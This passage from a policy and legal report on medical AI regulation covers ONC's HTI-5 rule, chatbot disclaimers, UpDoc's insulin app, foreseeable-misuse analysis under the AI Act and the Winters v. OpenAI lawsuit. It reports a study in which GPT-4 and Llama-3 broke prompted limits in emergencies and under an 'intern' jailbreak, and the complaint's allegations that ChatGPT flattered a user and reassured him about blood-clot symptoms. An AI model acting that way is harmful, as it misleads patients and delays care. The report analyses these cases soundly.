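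ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed removing, as Vaidya reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). It still removed the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

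Hospitals will lose this information unless developers would supply it anyway, in which case repealing the duty saves developers little. The loss matters most for tools outside device law, since FDA's labelling rules still apply to devices. The children's clinic loses nothing, because the rule never covered a general chatbot that staff open in a separate window.

| | FDA's draft for AI devices | ONC's rule for health-record software | Article 13 of the AI Act |
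|---|---|---|---|
| Who the product is for | Indication and intended use; performance by patient group | Intended patients, users and role in decisions | Intended purpose; performance for intended groups, where appropriate |
| What to avoid | Known limitations | Tasks, situations and populations the developer cautions against | Circumstances that create risks, including foreseeable misuse |
| Legal force | Recommendations, though the duty to give adequate directions is binding | Binding from January 2025; repealed in October 2026 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

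### Disclaimers and the people who see them

Many general chatbots carry a much shorter warning. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work on AI and patient information, reports that chatbot makers say their products are not for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

OpenAI's figures fit this description. The number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week rose in the months after the company launched ChatGPT Health with its disclaimer. The figures can't show how many would have asked without the disclaimer, but it didn't stop people from asking medical questions.

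A disclaimer could still be useful if it changed what people did with the answers. Someone who has read that a chatbot isn't for diagnosis may be quicker to call a doctor about a lump. A company couldn't see this effect in usage totals, but could test for it by showing the disclaimer to a random half of the users who describe symptoms and asking all of them a week later whether they had sought care.

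There are reasons to expect disclaimers to have only a small effect. A person who asks about a lump may never have opened the help page where the disclaimer appears. OpenAI's invitation to connect medical records and ask about test results will also probably make a stronger impression than one sentence about diagnosis. A reminder inside the answer is harder to miss, but it competes with the advice around it. If a chatbot tells a father that his daughter's fever can wait until morning and then suggests seeing a doctor if he is worried, the advice has already given him a reason not to worry. FDA made a similar point about such reminders in its August discussion paper.

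A disclaimer may improve the maker's legal position even if no user reads it. On the view that the maker's declaration should determine a product's intended use, the disclaimer defines that use as soon as the company publishes it. A company therefore has good reason to write a disclaimer but much less reason to find out whether it keeps users within the declared purpose.

### Telling the model to stay within the limits

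A developer can also state its limits on use to the model, which at least receives them every time. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this approach on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in their May and October 2024 versions.

The researchers told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that FDA had not authorised it, because it did not meet the criteria for a device. To keep that status, it could only provide information to support a health professional or make recommendations to one, and its advice must not replace or direct the professional's judgement. The researchers added that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in a time-critical emergency.

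The researchers then gave each model three requests. The first asked about preventive care for a hypothetical patient. The second described an emergency, which was cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose, depending on the clinical setting. The third was a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its limits, in which the user begged for help as "just an intern" who felt lost.

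They ran the five scenarios five times each, for 25 responses per model to each kind of request. They repeated the experiment with 48 examples of device and non-device advice, copied word for word from FDA's guidance. The table shows how often the final answer was device-like, meaning it contained the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment the rules prohibited.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
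|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The models followed the rules in low-stakes cases but broke them in emergencies, even though the rules for emergencies were the most explicit. Adding the examples made no overall difference to the emergency answers. GPT-4 broke the rules in every emergency even without the jailbreak involving an intern.

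Llama-3's score of zero for preventive care leaves out advice that it began to give and then withdrew. When given only the rules, it started to give device-like advice in four of those 25 responses, but the text disappeared and an apology replaced it, which suggests that a separate filter was checking the output. The same system withdrew this routine advice but let specific emergency advice, which was among the clearest breaches, through 13 times.

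With so few responses, the percentages are rough. Llama-3's 52% would be compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 70% even if all 25 responses were independent, and they are not fully independent because they come from repeated runs of five scenarios. GPT-4's result of 25 out of 25 is much less uncertain for these scenarios.

The models sometimes gave good advice even when they broke the rules. GPT-4 recommended epinephrine for anaphylaxis and naloxone, which reverses opioids, for the overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own selection of recommendations, where Llama-3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding. The entries may be mistakes in the table, but if they are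 correct, some of the device-like advice was also poor.

The study tested instructions in a prompt, which a hospital or a small software company can write more easily than other controls. It acknowledges that other ways of prompting might have worked better. A model's developer can also train the model to refuse. The study used FDA's 2022 guidance, which FDA replaced in January 2026. The new version is more relaxed about single recommendations but not about urgent decisions, so the emergency answers would probably still count as device-like.

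Both models are several generations old. Newer ones tend to follow instructions more closely, so the same test might well produce lower rates today. But that helps only if someone instructs the model to stay within its declared purpose, and OpenAI, for example, has worked with physicians to improve its chatbot's medical answers. When a current model answers a question about chest pain, it is usually doing what its maker intends, so the answer is little evidence of whether the maker could have prevented it.

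Weissman and colleagues conclude that a model authorised for a narrow use would need better methods to keep its output within that use. In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA proposed testing whether a device stays within scope, which would at least measure the problem before sale.

### A chatbot that can't choose the dose

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, avoids much of the problem through its design. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. A patient can talk to it by voice or chat, but the conversation doesn't decide how much insulin the patient should take. The app is available only on prescription, and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes roughly this sequence:

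1. A healthcare provider enters a treatment plan for the patient. It specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target for blood glucose, the rule for adjusting the dose and what to do about certain symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken. A glucose monitor can also send readings directly.
3. Software in the cloud computes the next instruction from the provider's plan.
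4. The app passes the instruction to the patient.

The company's summary, which FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter, describes UpDoc's limits. A dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the provider sets a different limit. A patient on 20 units could therefore move only to between 16 and 24 units, even if he argued with the chatbot for 40. UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, the app follows the plan. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

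UpDoc gives the same safe response to anything outside the plan, so its designers didn't have to predict every symptom patients might mention. A general chatbot, by contrast, produces some answer to almost any symptom.

The design also made UpDoc easier to authorise. Its maker showed that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older system that calculates insulin doses for the same kind of patient. The maker submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but no clinical studies. The clearance includes a plan for later changes, such as adding Spanish or Mandarin, and every change must keep the dosing deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

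Neither FDA document mentions a language model. That description comes from the company, which announced the product in June 2026 as the first cleared platform of its kind with patient-facing language models, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). Innolitics infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, based on the public documents, that a language model turns the conversation into structured data and passes it to the dosing software.

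If that is right, the weak point is the handover. A patient might say "one fifteen" and the model might record 150. The dosing software would then apply the doctor's rule correctly to the wrong number. The 20% limit would contain the harm from a single mistake, but not from the same mistake repeated every week.

UpDoc's design restricts what the product does much more firmly than which patients it is used for. Its labelling limits it to adults and excludes type 1 diabetes, but the prescriber has to check both. A doctor could prescribe it off-label to a 16-year-old, and the software would calculate doses by the same rules.

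Digital Health Insights reports that the Nixon Law Group, a law firm, thinks the clearance may be a "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" that needs no new regulatory process. This is plausible for tasks that a doctor can reduce to a rule in advance, such as adjusting insulin, which doctors already do with targets and step sizes. Working out why a patient is tired can't be reduced to a rule in this way, and a company that put a fixed protocol behind every such question would have a product much less useful than a general chatbot.

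### The same design at the children's clinic

Sorting parents' messages lies somewhere between those tasks, and a company could build a tool for it using UpDoc's approach. The clinic's nurses would write the rules, for example that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more goes to the top of the list. A language model would read each message and record the child's age, temperature and symptoms. Ordinary software would then apply the rules.

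If a parent wrote only that the baby "feels warm", the model would leave the temperature blank, and the software would send the message straight to a nurse. The model might still misread "three weeks" as "three months", but the clinic could check for that by comparing the ages in a few hundred messages with the ages the model recorded. This is far easier than judging whether forty messages are in the right order.

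The company would have to declare what the tool is for, and in the United States it would probably need FDA authorisation. It would also have to sell the tool to a clinic already paying for a chatbot that seems to do the job.

### What strict limits cost

UpDoc's lock is a sensible response to a new symptom in someone who takes insulin, but some of the patients it sends to a doctor will have only minor problems. If a general chatbot did the same for every symptom, it would send many healthy people to clinics, and FDA's discussion paper also counts over-referral as a failure.

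In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, obeying the rules could have been worse than breaking them. Bystanders can give epinephrine or naloxone, and a delay of minutes can harm the patient. A model that refused to recommend either drug would have kept its regulatory status while a patient stopped breathing. A strict reading of the ban on directives might have ruled out even "call emergency services". The researchers point out that no regulatory category yet exists for AI software that advises bystanders, although public health programmes encourage bystanders to take these steps.

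Filters that refuse off-label requests also block some harmless ones. Suppose one request in a thousand asks a chatbot to rank patients by urgency, and a filter blocks 95% of these and 1% of all other requests. In 100,000 requests, it would block 95 of the 100 rankings and 999 harmless requests, such as a receptionist's request to sort appointments by date. A company could loosen the filter to block fewer harmless requests, but more rankings would then get through.

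People who meet a refusal can go elsewhere, as delegates at the MHRA workshop warned when they discussed strict guardrails on regulated tools. In an invented example, a regulated health app wrongly reassures 1% of its users and a general chatbot wrongly reassures 5%. Stricter limits cut the app's rate to 0.5% but irritate some users, who switch to the chatbot. If more than about 11% of them switch, the total number of people wrongly reassured rises, because 0.11 × 5% + 0.89 × 0.5% is about 1%. The break-even point would be higher if the chatbot were nearly as good as the app. But a regulator that looked only at the app's error rate would record an improvement whether or not the total had fallen.

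Refusals do the least harm when the maker blocks a particular function and leaves the urgent advice in place. The clinic's chatbot could decline to rank forty messages and still point out that one of them describes a newborn with a fever who needs to see a doctor today. The nurse would get the most important fact without an untested ranking. Under FDA's guidance, though, that warning is specific advice about an urgent case, and such output can make software a device if its maker intends it.

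## Whether foreseeable-misuse analysis can work for general-purpose models

A company can stop its chatbot from ranking patients' messages only if someone there has thought of that use. Medical device makers have an established method for anticipating such uses before sale, best known in the form of the standard ISO 14971. Article 9 of the AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems. The method works well for a product with one job, and parts of it still work for a general-purpose model, but it is much harder to apply there.

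### The standard method

A maker that follows the method takes these steps:

1. It states the intended use, including the users, the setting and any patients.
2. It lists the misuse it can reasonably foresee.
3. It identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and the situations in which they could hurt someone.
4. It estimates each risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity.
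5. It reduces risks that exceed a limit it set in advance. It changes the design first, then adds protective measures, and uses warnings and training for what is left.
6. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.
7. It monitors the product after sale and returns to the earlier steps when it learns something new.

The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, also begins with the intended purpose and then covers misuse.

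The table applies the method to the chatbot at the children's clinic. In this hypothetical case, the company sells the chatbot to offices and has considered that clinics might use it. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | The company's analysis |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Drafting, summarising and sorting text in offices |
| Foreseeable misuse | Staff at children's clinics rank parents' messages by urgency |
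| Hazard | The chatbot ranks an urgent message too low |
| Hazardous situation | A newborn with a fever waits hours for a nurse |
| Severity | Death or lasting injury |
| Probability | 400 clinics rank 250 messages a week each, or 100,000 in total. One in 1,000 concerns a dangerously ill child (100). The chatbot ranks 10% of these too low (10), and the delay seriously harms one child in 20 (0.5 a week, or 26 a year) |
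| Limit set in advance | One such injury a year |
| Risk reduction | The chatbot refuses to rank health messages, and the refusal works 95% of the time |
| Remaining risk | 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 injuries a year, which is still too many |
| Monitoring | The company samples conversations for rankings that got through |

Even with rough numbers, the analysis is useful because it shows the company that a refusal alone isn't enough. But the result depends heavily on the number of clinics, which the company may not know. The remaining risk would be 0.13 injuries a year with 40 clinics, well within the limit, but 13 a year with 4,000.

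The unit of measurement matters too. Before the refusal, the risk is 26 injuries a year across all clinics, or five per million messages, which sounds much safer. The draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A provider could therefore choose both the limit and the unit that suit it, as long as it can defend them.

### What the AI Act requires for misuse

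The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, is less clear about misuse than about intended use. Paragraph 2(a) requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. Misuse first appears in paragraph 2(b), which requires the provider to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge from it. Paragraph 2(d) requires measures against the risks identified under 2(a).

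Read literally, those points would let a provider estimate the risk of a misuse and do nothing about it. That reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 5, which requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" as far as technically feasible. Providers must also warn about foreseeable misuse in the instructions. But paragraphs 6 and 8 link testing to the intended purpose, so a provider might test its ranking function on office emails and cover use in clinics only with a warning in the instructions.

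Two other provisions limit the duty. Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This excludes few chatbot risks, because the maker can nearly always add a warning. Recital 65 says that providers need not train a system further to address foreseeable misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so.

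The article applies only to high-risk systems, so a company that has kept its chatbot out of that class doesn't have to carry out this analysis, no matter how many people use the chatbot for purposes the company has excluded.

### Where the method breaks down

The method defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, but a general-purpose product may have no clear purpose. Almost every use of a chatbot, including the clinic's ranking, is intended if the company offers help with any task, and misuse if it offers help only with letters. The company has the same number of uses to analyse either way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, which further blur the distinction between intended use and misuse because they use foreseeability to help decide which uses are intended.

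Nobody can analyse all those uses separately. Suppose a company identifies 60 tasks, 40 kinds of user and 25 settings. An analyst who spent an hour on each of the 60,000 combinations and worked 1,800 hours a year would need 33 years. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes the key challenge at this stage as making sure that nobody overlooks a source of risk or a type of harm. It accepts that nobody can be certain of this, because people make mistakes.

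The estimates also go out of date. The table assumes that the chatbot ranks 10% of the most urgent messages too low, but an update could change that to 2% or 20% overnight. Even without an update, the figure may depend on how staff phrase the request. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that a language model can answer the same question differently even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

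### Working backward from what a model can do

The most developed proposal for adapting the method is in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025). The paper examines the risk-management rules in EU medical device law, using a hypothetical tool that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients for suspected lung cancer. The tool's maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, and excludes emergency care. Doctors upload X-rays and medical records, then ask questions in their own words.

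Those questions can change what the tool is for. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess, it may well answer, and it would then be diagnosing lung disease in general. The maker wrote its risk analysis for cancer, so the maker may not have estimated how often the tool misses an abscess.

Safeguards can also leave a risk in place. Suppose the tool invents symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the patient's notes, and wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Human reviewers can train the model to avoid obviously false statements, but the symptoms it lists are real symptoms of pneumonia that this patient doesn't have. More training on empyema might improve the model's reasoning about the disease without stopping it from inventing symptoms.

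The maker would also struggle to estimate how often this happens. When manufacturers can't estimate a probability, they may rank a hazard by severity alone. The tool looks too dangerous to sell if the maker treats every invented statement as potentially fatal, but rating such statements as low severity means accepting some that could kill.

Onitiu and colleagues also worry that a model may learn new uses from real-world data after release, without direct supervision, and that some of these uses might require a new conformity assessment. This part of their argument is less convincing, because many products use a fixed model between updates, and only the questions and the information supplied with them change. The maker of such a product can test each version before releasing it.

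Their solution is for the maker to "walk backward". It would start by exploring what the model can do within a task such as answering medical questions, and then work out which intended uses the results support. This includes deciding:

- which questions the tool should answer, and how doctors need to phrase them
- which risks each safeguard reduces, and for which tasks the remaining risk is tolerable
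- how to monitor errors that no safeguard removes, for example with software that checks the answers against known facts.

The maker still declares a use, but does so after testing the model and can revise the declaration later. Onitiu and colleagues illustrate the approach with their imaginary tool and don't test it on a real one. The approach covers only models that a developer has directed towards medicine, and the maker would need information from whoever built the underlying model.

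With a general chatbot, the process would have no natural end, because the company isn't trying to arrive at one use. But it is still a good way to discover misuse. If the company noticed that its chatbot will rank any list by urgency, it might ask who has such lists, and think of help desks, landlords, crisis lines and clinics. It could find the clinic this way without employing anyone who knows about paediatrics.

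### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse partly in terms of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which doesn't help much. The recitals refer to "readily predictable human behaviour", which suggests that a provider need not anticipate every eccentric use. The draft European standard from CEN and CENELEC adds that this includes the behaviour of all types of relevant users, and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so it covers well-meaning clinic staff as well as people who try to trick the chatbot. None of these definitions sets a minimum probability.

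A single minimum frequency for deciding which uses to analyse would be hard to justify. A use that occurs once in a million conversations may not be worth analysing if the worst result is an awkward letter. But if the worst result is a child's death and the product handles a billion conversations a week, the same rate means a thousand dangerous conversations every week.

*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating an AI system's ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what was foreseeable when deciding legal responsibility for harm caused by AI in the United States. It compares this with product liability cases, where manufacturers' internal risk assessments can show which hazards they knew or could have known about.

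Such evidence would be persuasive if the company had asked its own chatbot who might use it to rank messages, and its answer had included children's clinics. But a model can list thousands of possible uses on request, and after an accident a lawyer could nearly always find the relevant one among them. If appearing on such a list were enough, almost every use would be foreseeable. Using internal risk assessments as evidence could discourage companies from writing them, unless courts also gave weight to a failure to assess risks.

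Another proposal concerns how much a provider should do about the risks it finds. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls the Commission's original approach unworkable because it required providers to judge "any" remaining risk acceptable. It supports amendments that would add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits to that judgement. The final Article 9 refers to the "relevant" remaining risk and excludes risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce, but it has no explicit cost-benefit test.

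A test of how well the provider searched for misuse would be easier to apply than a test of what it predicted. A regulator would ask whether the provider searched as thoroughly as the possible harm deserved, using methods that a competent company would use. The maker of the clinic's chatbot could pass without thinking of clinics if it had looked carefully at tasks that involve deciding who waits for help, but it would fail if it had considered only the uses in its advertisements.

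### The case that it can work

Supporters of foreseeable-misuse analysis can answer much of the criticism by giving up the idea of a complete list.

A provider can group uses by what people rely on the product to do. A clinic that ranks messages, a crisis line that sorts callers and a landlord who sorts repair requests belong in one class, because they all use the chatbot to determine who waits. The provider can test the most demanding uses in that class. If 60,000 combinations reduce to 150 classes, and 20 of those could lead to death or serious injury, spending two weeks on each of the 20 would take one analyst 40 weeks instead of 33 years.

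The choice of classes affects which misuses a company finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that these categories overlap and don't cover everything. It defines misuse as deliberately using AI to cause harm. The clinic's ranking would come under malfunctions, since the staff mean well and the chatbot makes a mistake. Under the AI Act, the same ranking could be foreseeable misuse, and a company that searched only for malicious users would miss it.

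Classes can also hide important differences between groups of people. A chatbot might rank adults' messages well and children's badly, just as some X-ray software works well for adults and poorly for children. The provider therefore has to include the main groups in each test, which adds work but keeps it finite.

It also helps to start with the worst harms and reason backward to their causes, whereas Onitiu and colleagues start with the model's abilities. Suppose a company begins with the death of a newborn after a delay in treatment. A chatbot could contribute by reassuring a parent, ranking a message too low or leaving the fever out of a summary. The company can then train the chatbot to point out a newborn's fever whatever task it is doing. This would protect the child at the clinic even if the company had never considered that clinics might use the chatbot.

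Such a safeguard works only if the danger is visible in the conversation. A message about a feverish newborn is easy to recognise, but an unfair ranking of job applicants may look ordinary. The company would first need to know that people use the chatbot for hiring, then compare many rankings to find the pattern.

Updates are a smaller problem if the tests run automatically. A company with 500 test cases for each of its 20 most serious classes of misuse could run all 10,000 before every release, and add new classes as it learns what people do with the product. For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act already describes risk management as a continuous process and requires providers to evaluate risks that appear in monitoring data.

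### How well people anticipate misuse

No study appears to have measured what share of a general-purpose model's harmful uses a provider can foresee before release. A researcher would need a list of the harmful uses foreseen before release and a reasonably complete record of the harm that followed, and nobody has such a record.

Checklists are the simplest aid. Gipiškis and colleagues compiled a catalogue of risk sources and ways to manage them, from training data collection to the effects of a released system. They expect that using such a list will make people much less likely to overlook a risk, but they describe theirs as an incomplete starting point. Checklists are also better at reminding people of known problems than at revealing new ones.

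Expert panels can suggest how the use of a product will develop, as delegates at the MHRA's workshop did for two health products. Their predictions were plausible, but they could not compare them with later events. Predicting every use of a general chatbot is much harder.

A language model can produce a much longer list of possible misuses in minutes than a panel can, but someone then has to decide which entries matter. Models trained on similar text may also overlook the same misuses, so asking several of them could give false confidence.

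Adversarial testing, in which people try to make a product fail, gives firmer results, but only about the scenarios the testers choose. In Weissman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 broke its rules more often in plain emergencies than when the user posed as a desperate intern, so a tester who tried only such tricks would have missed the more frequent failure.

Conversation logs show how people use a model, and a company can use them to choose test cases. But the logs are available only after release, and public studies of them leave out most business use and any harm that followed the conversations.

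Incident reports record harm, but they are incomplete. Ong and colleagues warn that nobody can track the off-label use of medical language models, and that voluntary reporting by clinicians leads to missed and late reports. A false statement in an AI-written clinical note can be copied into later notes until nobody knows where it came from, so the doctor who acts on it has no reason to report an AI product.

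### Estimating what the search missed

A company can still estimate how much it has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A company could ask two teams to list serious misuses independently:

estimated total = (first team's list × second team's list) ÷ misuses on both lists

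If one team finds 40 misuses, the other finds 30 and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 58, so about 42 are missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every misuse is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. If both teams use the same checklist, 24 misuses might appear on both lists. The estimated total would then fall to 50, of which the teams would seem to have found 46. The search would look almost complete because the teams think alike. A high estimate is therefore better evidence that many misuses remain unfound than a low estimate is that few do.

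A similar method works for logs. Suppose a company sorts 100,000 conversations into kinds of use, and 400 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next conversation will be of a kind not yet seen is roughly 400 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4% (the Good–Turing estimate). For a product with ten million conversations a week, that is about 40,000 a week. The estimate could help the company decide whether to keep looking for new kinds of use, though it depends on how finely the company divides them and doesn't show which of the unseen ones are dangerous.

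### The European standard and the code of practice

The draft CEN and CENELEC standard, prEN 18228, is meant to show providers how to comply with Article 9. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard's criteria for an adequate search for misuse will therefore matter a great deal in practice.

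The standard isn't finished. The committee completed a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) acts as secretariat. The formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk rules apply. Germany's consultation ran until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft's page on the website of DIN, the national standards body. No result of the enquiry appears to be public yet.

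In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, a standard can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A request for the draft to explain foreseeable misuse more clearly might therefore have to wait until then.

A related standard on quality management failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. But on 19 October the Commission announced that it had cited the revised version, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The risk-management standard could also recover from a failed vote, though the delay would use up much of those eight months. The committee is also preparing a checklist for AI risk management, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

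Outsiders can barely follow this work because the projects are confidential. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her request matters especially for misuse because clinics and patients know about uses that the companies on a committee may never have seen.

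The standard concerns AI systems, while the EU's voluntary code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. The code asks providers to describe how people have used the model and how they expect it to be used. Because this description is part of a report on systemic risks, a provider could complete it without considering a clinic's inbox. The code also requires providers to make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Companies would do well to assign responsibility for ordinary misuse in the same way, because a list of possible misuses protects people only if someone has to act on it.

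### Who can foresee what, and when

The evidence supports a limited duty to foresee misuse. Companies can predict broad kinds of use and many serious harms before release, but they will discover many details only afterwards, and some of these are visible only to their customers.

| What someone has to foresee | When it becomes foreseeable | Who is best placed to foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Common questions in sensitive fields, such as health | Before release | The company that sells the product |
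| Use by large groups, such as children or speakers of other languages | Before release | The company that sells the product |
| A general weakness, such as overlooking a patient's age | Before release, through testing | The model's developer |
| Use of an ordinary function for a sensitive task, such as ranking patients | Before release as a class; in detail when an organisation adopts it | The selling company for the class; the organisation for the details |
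| Staff who gradually stop checking the output | After release | The organisation that employs them |
| A change in behaviour after an update | Before the update, through testing | Whoever makes the update |
| A rare harm spread across many organisations | After release | A regulator or company that collects reports from all of them |

In the children's clinic example, the company could have foreseen that some organisations would use its chatbot to decide who waits, and could have tested it for that use before release. But only the clinic could know how its nurse worked through the list.

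When a parent uses the chatbot at home, there is no organisation between the company and the user. Only the company can study such conversations in large numbers, so it has to do most of the work of foreseeing what could go wrong in them.

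## Who pays when an undeclared use causes injury

If a company fails to foresee a dangerous use of its chatbot, or foresees it and does too little, someone may be hurt and sue for compensation. Regulators consider what a product is for when deciding which rules apply before sale, whereas a court hearing an injury claim considers whether the product was defective or someone was careless. Under strict liability, a maker can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the maker or someone else failed to take reasonable care.

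The declared use matters less for both kinds of claim. A furniture maker intends its dining chairs for sitting, but people stand on them to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under someone doing that, the maker can't win just by saying it sold the chair for sitting. It usually has to guard against any use or misuse it could reasonably have expected.

A company that declares no medical use can lose a legal defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a Class III device blocks most state-law claims that its design or labelling was unsafe. A chatbot that has not been approved lacks this protection. The loss may be small in practice, because devices that take the easier notification route, as UpDoc did, get much less protection than approved ones.

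### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The following allegations come from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on the GPT-4o model. He first asked about geography, politics and the Bible, and later about his own health, uploading X-rays and laboratory results. In June 2025 he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop the service. Paramedics considered him stable, and he went home and described the episode to ChatGPT.

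ChatGPT attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It gave him a recovery plan that kept him mostly in a recliner, and said his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it praised him for "doing something incredibly brave".

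On 13 July, Winters asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT described it as "not something dangerous". Hours later he was in intensive care with blood clots in both lungs. His doctors concluded that the clots formed because he had moved so little, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

The doctors also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. This complicates the claim that the rest plan caused the illness, since some clots may have formed before he began resting in the recliner. But it supports a separate claim that ChatGPT's reassurance delayed treatment for a condition he already had, and Winters could win on that claim even if the first one fails.

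### The eight claims

| Claim | What Winters alleges | A difficulty for him |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and its risks outweighed its benefits | The court has to accept that ChatGPT is a product |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | The warning was too small and too general | Some early answers told him to see a healthcare provider |
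| Negligence in the design | A careful company would have tested the model for longer and built in hard stops for medical conversations | He has to show what a careful company would have done in 2024 |
| Negligence in failing to warn | OpenAI knew that people relied on ChatGPT for medical advice | The usage figure he cites dates from January 2026 and also covers wellness questions |
| Negligence through breach of licensing laws | ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence and implied that a licensed professional was giving the advice | California's law on AI that implies a healthcare licence took effect more than five months after his injury |
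| Unfair competition | OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and reliability | This law allows refunds and court orders, but not damages |
| Negligent undertaking, against Altman alone | Altman took over the safety work before release and cut it to days | He has to show that Altman personally took on that duty and that the haste contributed to his injury |
| Invasion of privacy | The product manipulated his thinking about his own health | He shared the information voluntarily, and the theory stretches the idea of privacy |

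Parts of the complaint seem to have been written for other cases. For example, his lawyers argue that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", but he does not describe it doing that. They also cite statutes on claims that survive a person's death. These slips can be corrected, but they make the complaint a poor guide to how strong each claim is.

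Winters also wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse diagnosis and treatment questions, with no way for users to get around the refusals, and to pause its consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Those orders would affect everyone who asks ChatGPT about a test result. A court could award him compensation without issuing either order.

### Marketing and design against the disclaimer

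The complaint quotes OpenAI's general disclaimer, a short label that read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Tech Justice Law contrasts this with OpenAI's assurances about safeguards and its statement that models like GPT-4o "can widen access to health-related information". It also cites ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default and let the product tailor answers to the user's symptoms and faith, and ChatGPT's offers of further help, such as "Would you like specific strategies to target your situation?"

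ChatGPT's answers allegedly included warnings less often as he used it more. In October 2024, it told him to consult a healthcare provider about numbness in his thigh. In June 2025, it wrote that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

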